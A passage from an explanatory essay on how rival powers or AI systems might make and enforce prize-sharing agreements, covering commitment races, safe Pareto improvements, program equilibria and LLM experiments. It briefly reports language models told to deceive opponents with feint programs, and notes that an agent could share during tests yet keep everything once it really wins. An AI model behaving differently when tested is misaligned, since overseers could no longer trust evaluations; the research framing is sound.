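Willis and colleagues assume that the players can make binding agreements and share a currency they all value equally. They leave the question of fairness open. When they tripled one player's rewards, a set of transfers that made both players cooperate also left them with equal amounts, and the player with the tripled rewards could reasonably object. They also point out that some players would refuse to sign. In Chicken, two drivers head towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve. A driver confident that the other will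 swerve expects a payoff of 4 without an agreement and only 3 with one.

### Merging instead of dividing

*The Hour I First Believed*, Scott Alexander's 2018 essay on his blog Slate Star Codex, describes a "values handshake" between a paperclip maximiser and a thumbtack maximiser. If both agree that the first has a 60 per cent chance of winning a war, they replace themselves with a jointly designed successor that wants paperclips and thumbtacks in a 60–40 mix. Alexander preferred this to dividing the universe because the successor could use each resource for whatever it suits best and would present a united front to any third party.

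Harsanyi's aggregation theorem explains what the successor's goal would have to look like. Suppose that the successor is itself a maximiser, that everyone agrees on the probabilities, and that the successor never passes over a plan that both parents would prefer. Harsanyi proved that its utility function must then be a weighted sum of theirs:

U = w_A × u_A + w_B × u_B

Every possible plan can be plotted as a point on a graph, with A's expected utility on one axis and B's on the other. The successor can also choose between plans by lottery, which fills in the straight line between any two points, so the set's outer edge has no dents. The plans on the upper right of that edge are efficient, meaning neither parent can gain unless the other loses. At each efficient point, a straight line can touch the edge with the whole set on one side of it. The line's slope gives a rate of exchange between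 A's utility and B's, and a successor using that rate would find no plan better than the one at that point. So every efficient bargain corresponds to some pair of weights on the two utilities.

The theorem does not determine the weights, so the parties still have to bargain over them. In the two-power model, weights of 0.785 and 0.215 would reproduce the Nash division, but weights equal shares there only because utility is logarithmic. With linear goals, as in Alexander's own example, a party could agree to a weight that leaves it with nothing. If a tonne of metal makes equally many paperclips or thumbtacks, a successor that gives paperclips a weight of 0.6 and thumbtacks 0.4 will make only paperclips, because each tonne is worth more that way. To get a 60–40 mix, the parents would have to give the successor a fixed quota for each product, which amounts to dividing the resources.

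A weighted sum works better when the parties want different resources. In Tomasik's example, each of two factions gets 80 per cent of its value from one kind of resource, planets for the first and stars for the second. If the weights are less lopsided than 80–20, such as 60–40, the successor uses each kind for the faction that prefers it. With weights of 85–15, it would use everything for the favoured faction. The factions therefore cannot safely set the weights equal to their odds of winning. They need to agree on an outcome, then choose weights that produce it.

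Merging has its clearest advantage when both sides value the same good. Suppose A has 60 per cent of the resources and B has 40 per cent, and each values a unit spent on some shared good at 0.7 of a unit spent on its own goal. If they divide the resources and each spends its share on its own goal, A gets 0.6 of the value of total victory and B gets 0.4. If a successor spends everything on the shared good, both get 0.7. A successor that maximises a weighted sum of their goals will do this as long as neither side's weight is above 0.7. They miss this gain if they divide the resources, because each side would rather leave the shared good to the other. If only B spent its share on the shared good, A would get 0.6 from its own resources and 0.28 from B's.

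A larger group could lose far more in this way, as Forethought's million galaxy owners would if each acted alone. But coordination would not increase spending on shared goods if, for instance, people always spent a fixed fraction of their budget on them, however cheap they became.

The parties can get some of these benefits without merging. A sharing treaty could require the winner to spend part of the prize on the shared good, and outsiders could probably check that spending more easily than the goals of a new mind. Both approaches give the parties a reason to misrepresent what they want. Forethought mentions an extreme version, in which an agent alters itself to stop valuing the shared good and so has no reason to spend anything on it.

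### When the promises do not match

Suppose the favourite publishes a promise based on its chance of winning and keeps 80 per cent, while the weaker power publishes one based on an equal split. Each promise is conditional on a matching one, so neither takes effect and the powers go back to competing. They lose a surplus of 8,400 units over a disagreement about 3,000 units. Parties that agree on the rule can still publish mismatched promises if both are too optimistic about their chances.

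The parties also have a reason to make such demands deliberately. If the favourite could first bind itself to accept nothing below 95 per cent, the weaker power would do best to sign, because the remaining 500 units are worth 2.7 to it and the contest only 0.8. If the weaker power instead bound itself first to leave the favourite just 20 per cent, the favourite would still slightly prefer those 2,000 units to the contest. Each therefore wants to commit before the other does, and before it has thought carefully about what the other might do. This is known as the commitment races problem.

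In its 2026 research agenda, the Center on Long-Term Risk, a group that studies how to prevent conflict between powerful AI systems, describes how such a race could end badly for both sides. Two AIs can each bind a successor to demand 60 per cent of a resource, but each needs time to verify what the other has done, so both may lock in the demand before either learns of the other's. They could promise to withdraw a demand that turns out to clash, but an AI may fear that a rival that knew this would demand more.

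One possible defence against greedy demands is to refuse them at random. Suppose two agents are dividing $10, and one demands $6 while the other thinks $5 is fair. If the second accepts with a probability slightly below five sixths, the first expects slightly less than $5, so it does better by asking for $5. This works against a rival that responds to incentives. A rival that has already committed itself to demanding $6, or sincerely believes that $6 is fair, will demand it anyway, and sometimes both will get nothing.

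### Fallbacks that leave nobody worse off

Agents that cannot agree on fair shares may still be able to agree on a less destructive way to handle the disagreement. A Pareto improvement is a change that benefits someone and harms nobody. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, Oesterheld and Conitzer developed the idea of a safe Pareto improvement, a change to how the parties bargain that leaves none of them worse off, however they would otherwise have played.

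In an example from the Center on Long-Term Risk, two agents negotiate over what values to give a successor. One demands 50 per cent and the other 80 per cent. These demands clash, and the second agent triggers a doomsday device. Suppose instead that both had added a clause to their strategies under which, if their demands clash and the other's strategy contains the same clause, each will try to take over without using doomsday devices. They would still fail to reach a deal, and neither would have lowered its demand or accepted the other's idea of fairness, but both would prefer an ordinary struggle to the device.

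The agents could disagree about which fallback to use, as they did about the shares. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) partly solves this problem for agents that can read each other's programs. Each program names a set of fallbacks it would accept, and this set can depend on the other program's set. If the sets overlap, the agents take an outcome from the overlap. An agent can safely add outcomes that raise its rival to the worst payoff the rival would get from any efficient deal, and no higher. Adding these gives the rival no new reason to reject the outcomes the agent likes best. If both agents do this, each is certain to get at least its own worst payoff from an efficient deal.

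This is a weak guarantee, because an agent's worst efficient deal may be to concede everything. In the two-power model, a power that conceded everything would be about as badly off as one that lost the contest, so the guarantee would recover none of the 8,400 units. The guarantee is much more valuable when fighting could destroy the things both sides want, because then even total surrender is better than fighting.

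Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton's *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* assumes that the agents commit simultaneously and that neither treats its own choice as evidence about the other's. It also assumes that everyone knows every commitment is credible. The agents know each other's possible strategies and how much each values every outcome, though the researchers expect that they could relax this condition. No agent believes that adding the fallback will make its rival bargain harder. Under these assumptions, adding the fallback never lowers an agent's expected utility. Because it may leave an agent indifferent, the proof also requires that indifferent agents prefer the fallback.

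A commitment race violates the first assumption, because each side tries to move before the other. It is also hard to make a commitment credible when it concerns what a winner will do later. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) studies safe Pareto improvements built from commitments that others can verify only afterwards.

The assumption about harder bargaining matters because a softer fallback makes aggression less risky. Suppose two equal rivals can each demand either 40 or 60 per cent of a prize. If both demand 40, they split the remainder and get 50 each. If one demands 60 and the other 40, each gets what it asked for. If both demand 60, they fight and get nothing. Demanding 60 is then the better choice only if a rival is more than 80 per cent sure the other will demand 40. If a fallback gives each of them 30 per cent after a clash, that threshold drops to 50 per cent. In the equilibrium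 where both sides choose at random, the fallback raises the chance of a clash from 4 to 25 per cent. Each side's average share falls from 48 to 45 per cent, although the fallback would have raised it if both had kept their old strategies.

*Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) avoids this by improving all the outcomes together so that the incentives stay the same. In one example, a game of Chicken, each player gets −9 if they crash and 3 if both swerve. If only one swerves, that player gets 1 and the other gets 5. The players agree to write down their moves and then act on them according to a fixed rule that changes every payoff v to 0.5v + 2.5. Each player now gets −2 if they crash and 4 if both swerve. If only one swerves, that player gets 3 and the other still gets 5. Because the rule halves every difference between payoffs,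 neither player has a reason to change their choice.

To produce these better payoffs, the players in this example use an extra move, conceding, which the second player would never choose on its own because swerving always gives it a higher payoff. If it concedes while the first player dares, the payoffs are 8 and 0. The first player then pays the second 3, which produces the required 5 and 3. When Sauerberg and Oesterheld tested their methods on randomly generated games, such payments made safe improvements considerably more common and more valuable. But they also tended to make it harder for the players to agree on which improvement to use, because payments can shift gains from one player to the other.

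The Center on Long-Term Risk's agenda leaves open when agents would still choose compatible fallbacks if one of them committed first. An agent might also raise its demands because it expected the fallback to protect it, so rivals would need a way to tell whether it had. The agenda considers requiring an agent to make the same demands whether or not its rival accepts the fallback. A stricter test would also require that the agent's demands not depend on whether it expects the rival to accept. The Center has not settled which test the rivals would need.

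The Center expects advanced AI systems to use safe Pareto improvements by default, but thinks the systems or their developers could rule these improvements out by mistake. One method requires an agent to adopt a surrogate goal, a harmless extra goal that rivals can threaten instead of what the agent really cares about. This may work only if the agent adopts the goal before making any other bargaining commitments. An agent that first committed to a share of the prize could therefore lose the chance to make a later conflict less destructive.

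## Publishing the promise and making it conditional

In the raffle contest for a prize of 100, an unconditional promise to share half lowers the promiser's own payoff, so both rivals promise nothing and get 25 each instead of 50. Now suppose the rivals can read each other's promises before spending anything on the contest, and the winner always keeps its promise. Each then has a third option, the conditional promise: "I share half if and only if you would share half with me." The payoffs are as follows, with A's first.

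| | B promises conditionally | B promises unconditionally | B promises nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A promises conditionally | 50, 50 | 50, 50 | 25, 25 |
| A promises unconditionally | 50, 50 | 50, 50 | 12.5, 62.5 |
| A promises nothing | 25, 25 | 62.5, 12.5 | 25, 25 |

If both agents publish the conditional promise, neither gains by changing its own. An agent that withdraws its promise also cancels its rival's, so its payoff drops from 50 to 25. The payoff of 62.5 that made cheating attractive is available only when the rival shares unconditionally.

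Mutual refusal remains an equilibrium too. If B promises nothing, A gets 25 whether or not it publishes the conditional promise. But once A has published, B can raise its own payoff from 25 to 50 by doing the same. If publishing is free, it should therefore be easy to get two silent rivals to promise. If drafting a promise or checking the other's takes even a little effort, though, rivals that expect silence from each other could both stay silent.

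"I will if you will" also leaves open what happens. Bastianello and Ismail (2021), in *Conditional strategy equilibrium*, give the example of two people planning a holiday. If each goes exactly when the other goes, their plans are consistent with both going and with both staying at home. If one of them instead goes exactly when the other stays at home, no outcome is consistent with their plans. Under Bastianello and Ismail's rule, the players take a consistent outcome that is at least as good for everybody as any other consistent outcome. If there is no such outcome, everybody gets the worst payoff in the game. Two conditional promises then lead to sharing, because both agents prefer 50 to 25.

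This rule needs someone or something to apply it, such as a trusted third party or a computer that receives both promises. With four or more players, the rule also allows any outcome to be an equilibrium, even one in which nobody shares, because no single player can create an agreement by changing its own promise.

### Matching the text

A player could also make its promise depend on what its rival has published rather than on what the rival will do. The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz developed this idea in 2004 under the name program equilibrium. Each player submits a program that can read the other's program before it acts, and a pair of programs is an equilibrium if neither player could gain by submitting a different one. Oesterheld (2022), in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, traces the simplest example to work by McAfee in 1984 and Howard in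 1988. In the contest, a program of this kind would compare the rival's program with itself, share half the winnings if the two were identical, and otherwise keep everything.

A program can compare two texts without predicting anything, so there is no circularity. If both rivals submit this program, both share. If either rival changes its program, the other's program keeps everything, so the rival that made the change gets at most 25.

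Tennenholtz also proved a folk theorem, a type of result that describes every payoff an equilibrium can produce. As Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) state it in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, programs can support any payoffs the players could actually produce, provided each player gets at least the lowest payoff the others could force on it. In the contest that minimum is 25, because an agent can always get 25 by promising nothing.

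The theorem therefore allows unfair treaties as well as fair ones. Suppose the agreed programs make A always promise half, while B promises half only a third of the time. A then expects 25 and B about 58.3. Neither can do better by changing its program, although B gets the whole benefit of the treaty. Readable promises make a fair treaty possible, but the parties still have to agree on it.

Exact matching is also fragile. Cooper and colleagues point out that if someone in another community writes a slightly different version of the program, the two versions will defect on each other. One agent might write "half" and another "50 per cent", and both would lose 25 units because their wording differed. A group could avoid this by publishing a standard text, which could set different shares for a favourite and a weaker rival as long as it listed what each owed. But the standard text would exclude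 every agent that had reached the same idea independently.

In 2010, Adam Kalai, Ehud Kalai, Ehud Lehrer and Dov Samet proved a similar folk theorem for commitment devices in general. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) describes their main interest as commitments between human institutions, such as legal contracts and pricing policies. Each device responds to the other side's device instead of the other side's action, which removes the circularity in "I go if you go". The players can also choose whether to make their devices readable. In a sharing treaty, a signatory would have to treat a rival that concealed its device as a non-signatory. The theorem broadens the idea from programs to contracts and constitutions, but it only establishes that suitable devices exist, and two devices drafted separately could still fail to recognise each other.

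### Proving that the rival will share

A program can tolerate differences in wording if it examines what the rival's program will do. Critch and colleagues call one such program DUPOC, short for "Defect Unless Proof of Cooperation". It searches for a mathematical proof, up to some maximum length, that the rival will share with it. It shares if it finds one and otherwise keeps everything. No rival can exploit DUPOC, because it shares only after proving that the rival will share, and a sound proof system proves only true statements.

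When two copies of DUPOC meet, both share. This result is less obvious because each program shares only if it first finds a proof that the other shares, and otherwise keeps everything, so each one's choice depends on the other's. Both searches succeed because of a result in logic that Martin Löb published in 1955.

Löb's theorem concerns formal systems strong enough for ordinary arithmetic. If such a system can prove "if P has a proof, then P is true", it can also prove P. Let P be the statement "both programs share".

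1. Suppose that P has a proof. Each program would find it, learn that its rival shares, and share.
2. So if P has a proof, P is true. The system can establish this from the two programs' code, without knowing whether P has a proof.
3. By Löb's theorem, the system can therefore prove P.
4. Each program finds the proof and shares.

The argument as given ignores the limit on the length of proofs. Critch showed in 2019 that the result still holds with a limit, if the limit is high enough. In an example from Critch and colleagues, a program that considers only proofs of up to 10 characters cannot prove even that a rival written to always defect will defect, but a limit of a billion characters is more than enough.

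The choice of default affects the outcome. Two programs that each promise "I share unless I can prove that you will keep everything" both keep everything, even though this promise sounds more generous. If P is now the statement that both keep everything, Löb's theorem implies that each program finds a proof that the other will refuse to share. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) also shows that when this trusting program meets DUPOC, the trusting program shares and DUPOC keeps everything, so in the contest they would get 12.5 and 62.5 respectively.

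The proof uses a symmetry. Swapping "share" and "keep" throughout one program turns it into the other, and the same swap turns any proof about them into another proof of equal length. The two programs must therefore act in opposite ways. Nobody can exploit DUPOC, so it must be the one that keeps everything. A treaty drafted this way should make refusal the default and require proof before sharing.

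Oesterheld describes two variants of DUPOC. The first needs to prove only that the rival will share if it does. The second, PrudentBot, must also prove that the rival would refuse a program that never shares. PrudentBot therefore keeps everything when it meets an unconditional sharer, which earns it 62.5 in the contest instead of 50. DUPOC and both variants share with one another, even though their code and reasoning differ. None of them shares with the exact-copy program, which refuses everyone except its copies.

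These programs must be able to reason about their rivals. Cooper and colleagues note that it may be hard or impossible to prove anything useful about the output of a large neural network. Proof therefore solves the problem of differing texts mainly for agents with fairly simple code.

### Simulating the rival

A program can also find out what its rival does without a proof, by running the rival's code. In Alexander's story, 9-tsiak negotiated in roughly this way with a simulated superintelligence. But if each program simulates the other before acting, each simulation has to run another simulation, and the process never ends.

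In 2019, Oesterheld proposed stopping the regress by giving each program a small random chance, ε (epsilon), of sharing outright. Otherwise, the program simulates its rival and copies what the simulated rival does. When two such programs meet, one of the nested simulations will eventually share outright. Each program above it in the chain copies that choice, so both real programs share. With ε at 5 per cent, each real program starts a chain of 19 simulations on average.

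The random chance must not be too large. A rival that always keeps everything gets 62.5 when the program shares outright and 25 when it does not, for an average of

25 + 37.5ε

The rival's payoff stays at or below the 50 it could get by cooperating as long as ε is no more than two thirds. When ε is 5 per cent, the rival gets only about 26.9. The program gets about 24.4 against such a rival, slightly less than the 25 it would get by promising nothing. Publishing alone therefore brings a small loss, which it did not when the conditional promise worked perfectly.

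Simulation can handle a neural network as long as the simulating program can run the network. The simulating program also shares with DUPOC, and with PrudentBot if PrudentBot tolerates the simulating program's small chance of sharing regardless of its opponent.

Larger groups are more difficult. With three players, each program has two rivals to simulate, and each simulated rival has two of its own to simulate. If ε is 5 per cent, every simulation starts 1.9 new ones on average, so the total may grow without limit. A program could simulate just one rival chosen at random, but if that rival refused to share, the program could not tell whether the rival was cheating or punishing the third player for cheating.

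Cooper and colleagues solve this by giving all the programs the same list of random numbers. The list determines how many levels of simulation to run, and each simulated program receives a shortened list, so it runs fewer levels than the program simulating it. A program can then simulate all its rivals and identify which one refused first. With the shared list, programs of this kind can support any achievable payoffs that give each player more than the minimum the others could force on it. Cooper and colleagues proved that simulation without the list cannot achieve everything that exact matching can. A treaty with many signatories might therefore need a public source of random numbers as well as public promises.

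### When agents can only partly read each other

All these constructions assume that each agent can read its rival completely. People and companies can usually learn only part of each other's intentions, and the same may be true of AI systems. Capraro and Halpern (2016), in *Translucent Players*, use this partial visibility to explain why people cooperate in experiments where defecting would pay them more. A player who considers defecting may worry that others will notice the intention and respond.

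In the contest, even a modest chance of being noticed can deter cheating. Suppose that both agents plan to promise half and A considers secretly planning to keep everything. If B notices, it withdraws its own promise and A gets 25. If B does not notice, A gets 62.5. If B's chance of noticing is above one third, cheating gives A less on average than the 50 it would get by cooperating. But this calculation assumes that B is a conditional cooperator. In a mixed population, an agent also has to consider rivals who never intend to share.

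In *Morals by Agreement*, Gauthier addressed this problem by comparing constrained maximisers, his conditional cooperators, with straightforward maximisers, who do whatever benefits them most given what others do. If everyone's disposition were completely visible, constrained maximisers would do better, because only they could make beneficial agreements. Gauthier then assumed that people are translucent, meaning that others can judge their dispositions better than by guessing but not with certainty.

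Esmaeili (2021), in *Prisoner's Dilemma in Maximization constrained*, sets out Gauthier's calculation. An agent gets 1 if it exploits a cooperator and 0 if another agent exploits it. Mutual cooperation gives each agent u'' and mutual refusal gives each u', where u'' is larger than u' and both lie between 0 and 1. The calculation also needs three probabilities:

- p is the probability that two constrained maximisers who meet will recognise each other and cooperate.
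- q is the probability that a constrained maximiser who meets a straightforward one will fail to recognise it but be recognised, and so be exploited.
- r is the proportion of constrained maximisers in the population.

Everyone starts from u', the payoff of mutual refusal. A constrained maximiser gains u'' − u' when it cooperates with another, which happens with probability rp. It loses u' when a straightforward maximiser exploits it, which happens with probability (1 − r)q. It therefore expects

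u' + rp(u'' − u') − (1 − r)qu'

A straightforward maximiser gains 1 − u' when it exploits a constrained one, which happens with probability rq, so it expects

u' + rq(1 − u')

The constrained maximiser does better when

p/q > (1 − u')/(u'' − u') + (1 − r)u'/(r(u'' − u'))

The left-hand side compares how well constrained maximisers recognise one another with how often impostors fool them. The first term on the right compares the gain from exploiting someone with the gain from cooperating. The second term is the extra accuracy constrained maximisers need because some agents they meet try to exploit them. This term grows as constrained maximisers become rarer.

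We can apply this to the contest by subtracting 12.5 from each payoff and dividing by 50. Exploiting a rival is then worth 1, being exploited is worth 0, u'' is 0.75 and u' is 0.25. The condition becomes p/q > 1.5 + 0.5(1 − r)/r.

| Constrained maximisers in the population | p/q must exceed |
|---|---|
| 90% | 1.56 |
| 50% | 2 |
| 25% | 3 |
| 10% | 6 |
| 1% | 51 |

Suppose p is 60 per cent and q is 20 per cent, so the ratio is 3. If half the population are constrained maximisers, each of them expects 31.25 units from the contest and each straightforward maximiser expects 28.75. If only a tenth are, the figures are 24.25 and 25.75. At this level of accuracy, conditional sharing is the better strategy once more than a quarter of the population practises it. If agents tend to adopt whichever strategy does better, conditional sharing will spread above that point and die out below it. When the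 ratio is below 1.5, it does worse even when almost everyone practises it.

When promises are perfectly readable, q is zero, and even a rare signatory loses nothing by publishing. But if impostors can fool signatories, the first few signatories may lose more to impostors than they gain from each other. They could start by dealing mostly among themselves, which would raise r for the meetings they have. They could also demand stronger evidence before sharing, but that would probably reduce p as well as q, because they would turn away some genuine signatories.

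Gauthier concluded that agents who want to benefit from cooperation should get better at judging others. He also thought they should refuse very unequal deals. An agent known to accept anything better than no cooperation will get offers that are barely better. In the contest, such an agent might accept little more than 25 under one of the one-sided treaties that Tennenholtz's theorem allows.

Gauthier's calculation left out cases in which one constrained maximiser mistakes another for a cheat and exploits it. In *Constrained maximization reconsidered* (1994), Franssen added these cases but argued that the model has a deeper flaw, because it may apply only to a single agent entering a population that follows fixed rules. If the others are also choosing their dispositions, an agent can't treat r as given. Even a practice that benefits an agent at today's r is safe only if the others have no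 reason to leave it.

Agents also need to know how good others are at judging them. *Morals by Agreement* treats detecting dispositions as an individual skill, but according to *A Multi-Stage Game Model of Morals by Agreement* (1996), each player's skill must also be common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, knows that everyone else knows it, and so on. A signatory with excellent judgement may still attract cheats who believe they can fool it.

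Gauthier's inequality compares dispositions, so it does not answer the objection that a disposition can benefit an agent even when the act it requires does not. Once an agent has won, it has already received the benefit of its rival's restraint. Gauthier also didn't specify how an agent would bind its later choices. A published program would bind them only if it controlled what the winner did.

### What learning agents do with readable programs

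In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) tested whether large language models can use one another's code in this way. They first asked models to predict whether each of 239 existing programs for the repeated prisoner's dilemma would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperated. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88 per cent of the time after the researchers removed comments and disguised the programs' names, and 84 per cent of the time after they replaced every name in the code with a meaningless string. The models had more trouble with programs that made random choices.

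The researchers then had copies of Kimi K2, a Chinese model, write programs to play against each other. Some copies were to maximise their payoff, some to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and some to use deception where it helped. Each pair of agents played two games, the repeated prisoner's dilemma and a game of collecting coins on a grid, in which taking the other player's coins hurts that player. In each of ten stages, each agent wrote a program that could read its opponent's code, and the two programs played ten rounds. Before writing the next program, each agent could study its opponent's previous code and the results. The researchers repeated the experiment ten times.

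The agents told to deceive tried to exploit their opponents most often, and only they made much use of feints, programs written mainly to mislead. But they did not substantially outperform their opponents. All three types of agent earned the most against honest agents. The honest agents lost only a moderate amount to the other two types, and they responded mostly with defensive measures.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also used the average payoffs to simulate a population in which successful types become more common. In the coin game, the plain payoff maximisers took over completely. In the prisoner's dilemma, a population of honest agents was stable, and so was a population of deceptive ones. The starting mix of types determined which one the simulation reached.

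The experiment is good evidence that language models can understand and respond to each other's strategies, but weaker evidence that they would settle on a conditional promise to share a prize. The programs read their opponents' code most in the first stage and much less afterwards. In the prisoner's dilemma, the agents moved towards simple rules similar to tit for tat, which copies the opponent's last move. Such rules work only if there is another round. There may not be one after a contest for everything, so the winner's rivals would have to rely on the code.

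Agents that learn by gradual adjustment may also fail to discover conditional cooperation. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner mention an earlier experiment in which learning agents that could see each other's strategies did not reach cooperative equilibria. *Parametric Open Source Games* (Todorov, ten Napel and Müller, 2026) offers a possible explanation. In its model, each agent sets a number that makes it more likely to cooperate. Its behaviour also depends on its rival's number, and γ (gamma) is the strength of that influence relative to the influence of its own number.

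A selfish agent that starts from even odds of cooperating gains by raising its number only if γ is above a threshold, which is one third for the contest's payoffs. Raising its number makes the agent more likely to promise half, which lowers its payoff by 12.5, but also makes its rival more likely to promise half, which raises its payoff by 37.5. When Todorov and colleagues let neural networks learn how strongly to respond to each other, those that began above the threshold learned to cooperate, but those that began with no response did not do so reliably, even though they could read each other.

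Duclaux and colleagues gave programs partial information about which program they faced. When programs required 80 per cent confidence before cooperating, every equilibrium was mutual defection if the information removed 47 per cent of their uncertainty. At 48 per cent, a fully cooperative equilibrium appeared, and every simulated population reached it. More cautious programs needed more information. Mutual defection remained an equilibrium however much information the programs had.

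The information must also cover what an agent will do when it really wins. Duclaux and colleagues proved that if each player can always swap its program for one that looks the same to the other but acts differently, readable programs add no new equilibria in which each player submits a single program. In the contest, that would leave mutual refusal as the only such equilibrium. Rivals that test each other before the contest face this problem if an agent can tell a test from a real victory, because it could share in every test and still keep the whole prize when it wins.

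## Binding the winner

In the square-root example, a winner that promised an equal split holds 100 units and owes 37.5 of them to a rival that can no longer make it pay. Paying would lower its utility from 10 to about 7.91.

Political scientists call this a commitment problem. Two sides know of a deal that both prefer to fighting, but one of them would later gain by breaking it, so they cannot rely on it. In Fearon's example, two gunslingers would each most like to shoot the other in the back, but both prefer leaving each other alone to a gunfight. Without a sheriff, neither can trust the other to keep the peace. The threat of retaliation supports cooperation in many repeated games, but it fails here because the first betrayal kills the person who would retaliate.

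### Victory as a shift in power

Fearon shows how the same problem can start a war between two states that understand each other perfectly. In his model, states A and B divide a prize worth 1 in every period, and A is growing stronger. A demands a share, and B either accepts it or fights a war whose winner takes the whole prize from then on.

The result depends on the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that is the weight given to the next period relative to the present one. At 0.9, a prize worth 1 in every period is worth 10 in total. Suppose that B has an even chance of winning a war now but only a 10 per cent chance from the next period on, and that a war would cost it 1. Attacking now is worth 5 − 1 = 4 to B. If B waits, A can offer it at most this period's whole prize, worth 1. From the next period on, a war would be worth 1 − 1 = 0 to B, so A could demand everything. B therefore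 attacks, although both states would prefer to split the prize equally for ever, which is worth 5 to each. A would willingly promise to keep taking only half, but B knows that A would gain by demanding more once it was strong.

Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, found this mechanism behind several kinds of war. Bargaining breaks down when power shifts by more, from one period to the next, than the surplus the two sides would save by not fighting. If war destroys a fraction d of the prize, and a rival's chance of winning is about to rise by Δ, a sufficiently patient state attacks first when

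Δ(1 − d) > d

If war would destroy 20 per cent of the prize, a shift of more than 25 percentage points in the odds of winning is enough to cause an attack. A rival's rise from even odds to certain victory is a shift of 50 points, so it leads to an attack unless fighting would destroy at least a third of the prize. A signatory that doubts the promise may therefore try to sabotage the likely winner while it still can. A favourite that could bind itself to share the prize would have to pay later, but it would be safer from sabotage in the meantime.

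Powell argues that drawing lots for an indivisible prize has the same problem, because whoever lost the draw could start the war anyway. Powell compares this to arbitration, which saves the parties the cost of a trial only if the loser cannot go to court afterwards.

In *The Armed Peace*, Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007) argue that a large shift in power is not enough to cause a war. In their model, a war is a series of battles with a chance to negotiate before each one. A state could deter a surprise attack by threatening a long fight, but the threat is not credible because both sides would want to settle soon after the attack. It becomes credible only when fighting has destroyed so much that neither side has much to gain from continuing. By their count, 67 of the 104 interstate wars between 1816 and 1991 ended short of total military victory. A loser that can still fight has some leverage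 over the winner, so the commitment problem is worst in contests that leave the loser with nothing.

### Repeated contests

Much of the theory of sharing without enforcement comes from economists who study farming villages. Coate and Ravallion (1993), in *Reciprocity Without Commitment*, modelled two self-interested households with uncertain incomes and no formal way to enforce a contract. A household with a good harvest helps one with a bad harvest, because refusing would end the help it could expect in later years. In their model, the payment depends only on the current harvests. Kocherlakota (1996) and Ligon, Thomas and Worrall (1997), in *Informal Insurance Arrangements in Village Economies*, also let it depend on earlier events.

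In the square-root example, winning is like having a good harvest. Suppose A and B repeat the contest forever, with even odds each time, and neither can save anything between rounds. If a winner ever keeps everything, sharing stops for good.

A winner that breaks an equal split gains 10 − 7.91 = 2.09 in utility at once. In every later round it expects 7.5 instead of 7.91, a loss of 0.41. With a discount factor of δ, those later losses are worth 0.41 × δ/(1 − δ) today, so the winner should pay if

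δ ≥ 2.09/(2.09 + 0.41) ≈ 0.84

*Riskiness, Risk Aversion, and Risk Sharing* (Laczó, 2008) proved the general formula, which divides the immediate gain from keeping everything by the sum of that gain and the loss in each later round.

Less patient agents can still share something. The first unit a winner hands over lowers its utility by about 0.05. In each later round, if sharing continues, it is equally likely to lose another 0.05 or to gain 0.10 from a unit it receives, an average gain of 0.025. The later gains outweigh the initial loss if δ/(1 − δ) is above 2, which requires the discount factor δ to be above two thirds.

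| Discount factor | Largest transfer that repetition supports |
|---|---|
| 0.65 | none |
| 0.70 | 6.3 |
| 0.75 | 16.9 |
| 0.80 | 28.4 |
| 0.84 or more | 37.5 (equal split) |

Laczó proved that when the total to be shared is constant, as it is here, more risk-averse agents can sustain full sharing at lower discount factors. With logarithmic utility instead of the square root, the threshold in the example falls from 0.84 to 0.68. In Forethought's two-power model, where the stakes are much higher, the threshold is only about 0.15, because the winner gives up 0.30 in utility by sharing equally but would lose 1.70 in every later round by refusing. However, the high stakes that make this treaty easier to sustain also make another contest less likely, since a power with 10,000 times its rival's resources may never have to compete with that rival again.

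Parties that seldom need to share must also be more patient for sharing to work. In an example from Ligon and colleagues, each of two households has a 10 per cent chance of losing half its income in any year. By Laczó's formula, full sharing then requires a discount factor of about 0.96. When households are less patient than that, the best arrangement resembles a loan. The household that received help makes repayments in years when both do equally well, until either has another bad year and the old debt lapses. The prospect of repayment makes the lucky household willing to give more. Rivals that compete only occasionally could do the same, with the loser of one contest receiving a share of the winnings and repaying part of it before the next contest.

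The threat to stop sharing must itself be believable. With a discount factor of 0.95, seven rounds without sharing are enough to make a cheat lose more than it gained. But the victim also loses 0.41 in each of those rounds, so both sides would be better off if the victim forgave the cheating and sharing resumed at once, much as both sides in Leventoğlu and Slantchev's model want to settle soon after a surprise attack. A winner that expected to be forgiven within six rounds would gain by cheating.

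The analysis so far has assumed that no win is final. Ligon and colleagues note that their theory requires only some chance that the relationship will continue, which the parties include in their discount factor. If each win has a chance h of ending the contest, a discount factor of 0.95 becomes 0.95(1 − h). Full sharing fails once h is above about 12 per cent. At 20 per cent, the prospect of future rounds can sustain a transfer of about 19 units, and above 30 per cent it can sustain none.

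These limits are the same if a winner learns at once whether its victory is final. But a winner that knows it will never compete again has no future sharing to protect, so it keeps everything, however patient it is. The treaty would then pay out after every contest except the last, which is likely to be the one in which the loser most needs the money. If everyone knew from the start which round would be last, even the earlier payments would stop. Nobody would share in the last round, so the winner of the round before would have no reason to share either, and the same argument applies to each earlier round in turn.

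### Paying before anyone has won

The parties can avoid relying on the winner to pay by transferring resources while both can still fight. In the model in *Peace agreements without commitment* (Beviá and Corchón, 2009), either of two countries can give resources to the other, and then either can declare war. If there is a war, each decides how much to spend on it. In the simplest version, the war works like the raffle model, and the winner takes everything that is left.

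Suppose the richer country has 90 units and the poorer 10, and that whatever they spend on war is lost. The poorer country does better by attacking. It would spend all 10 units and the richer country would spend about 22, which gives the poorer country a 32 per cent chance of winning the remaining 68. On average, it would end up with about 22 units, more than twice what it has now.

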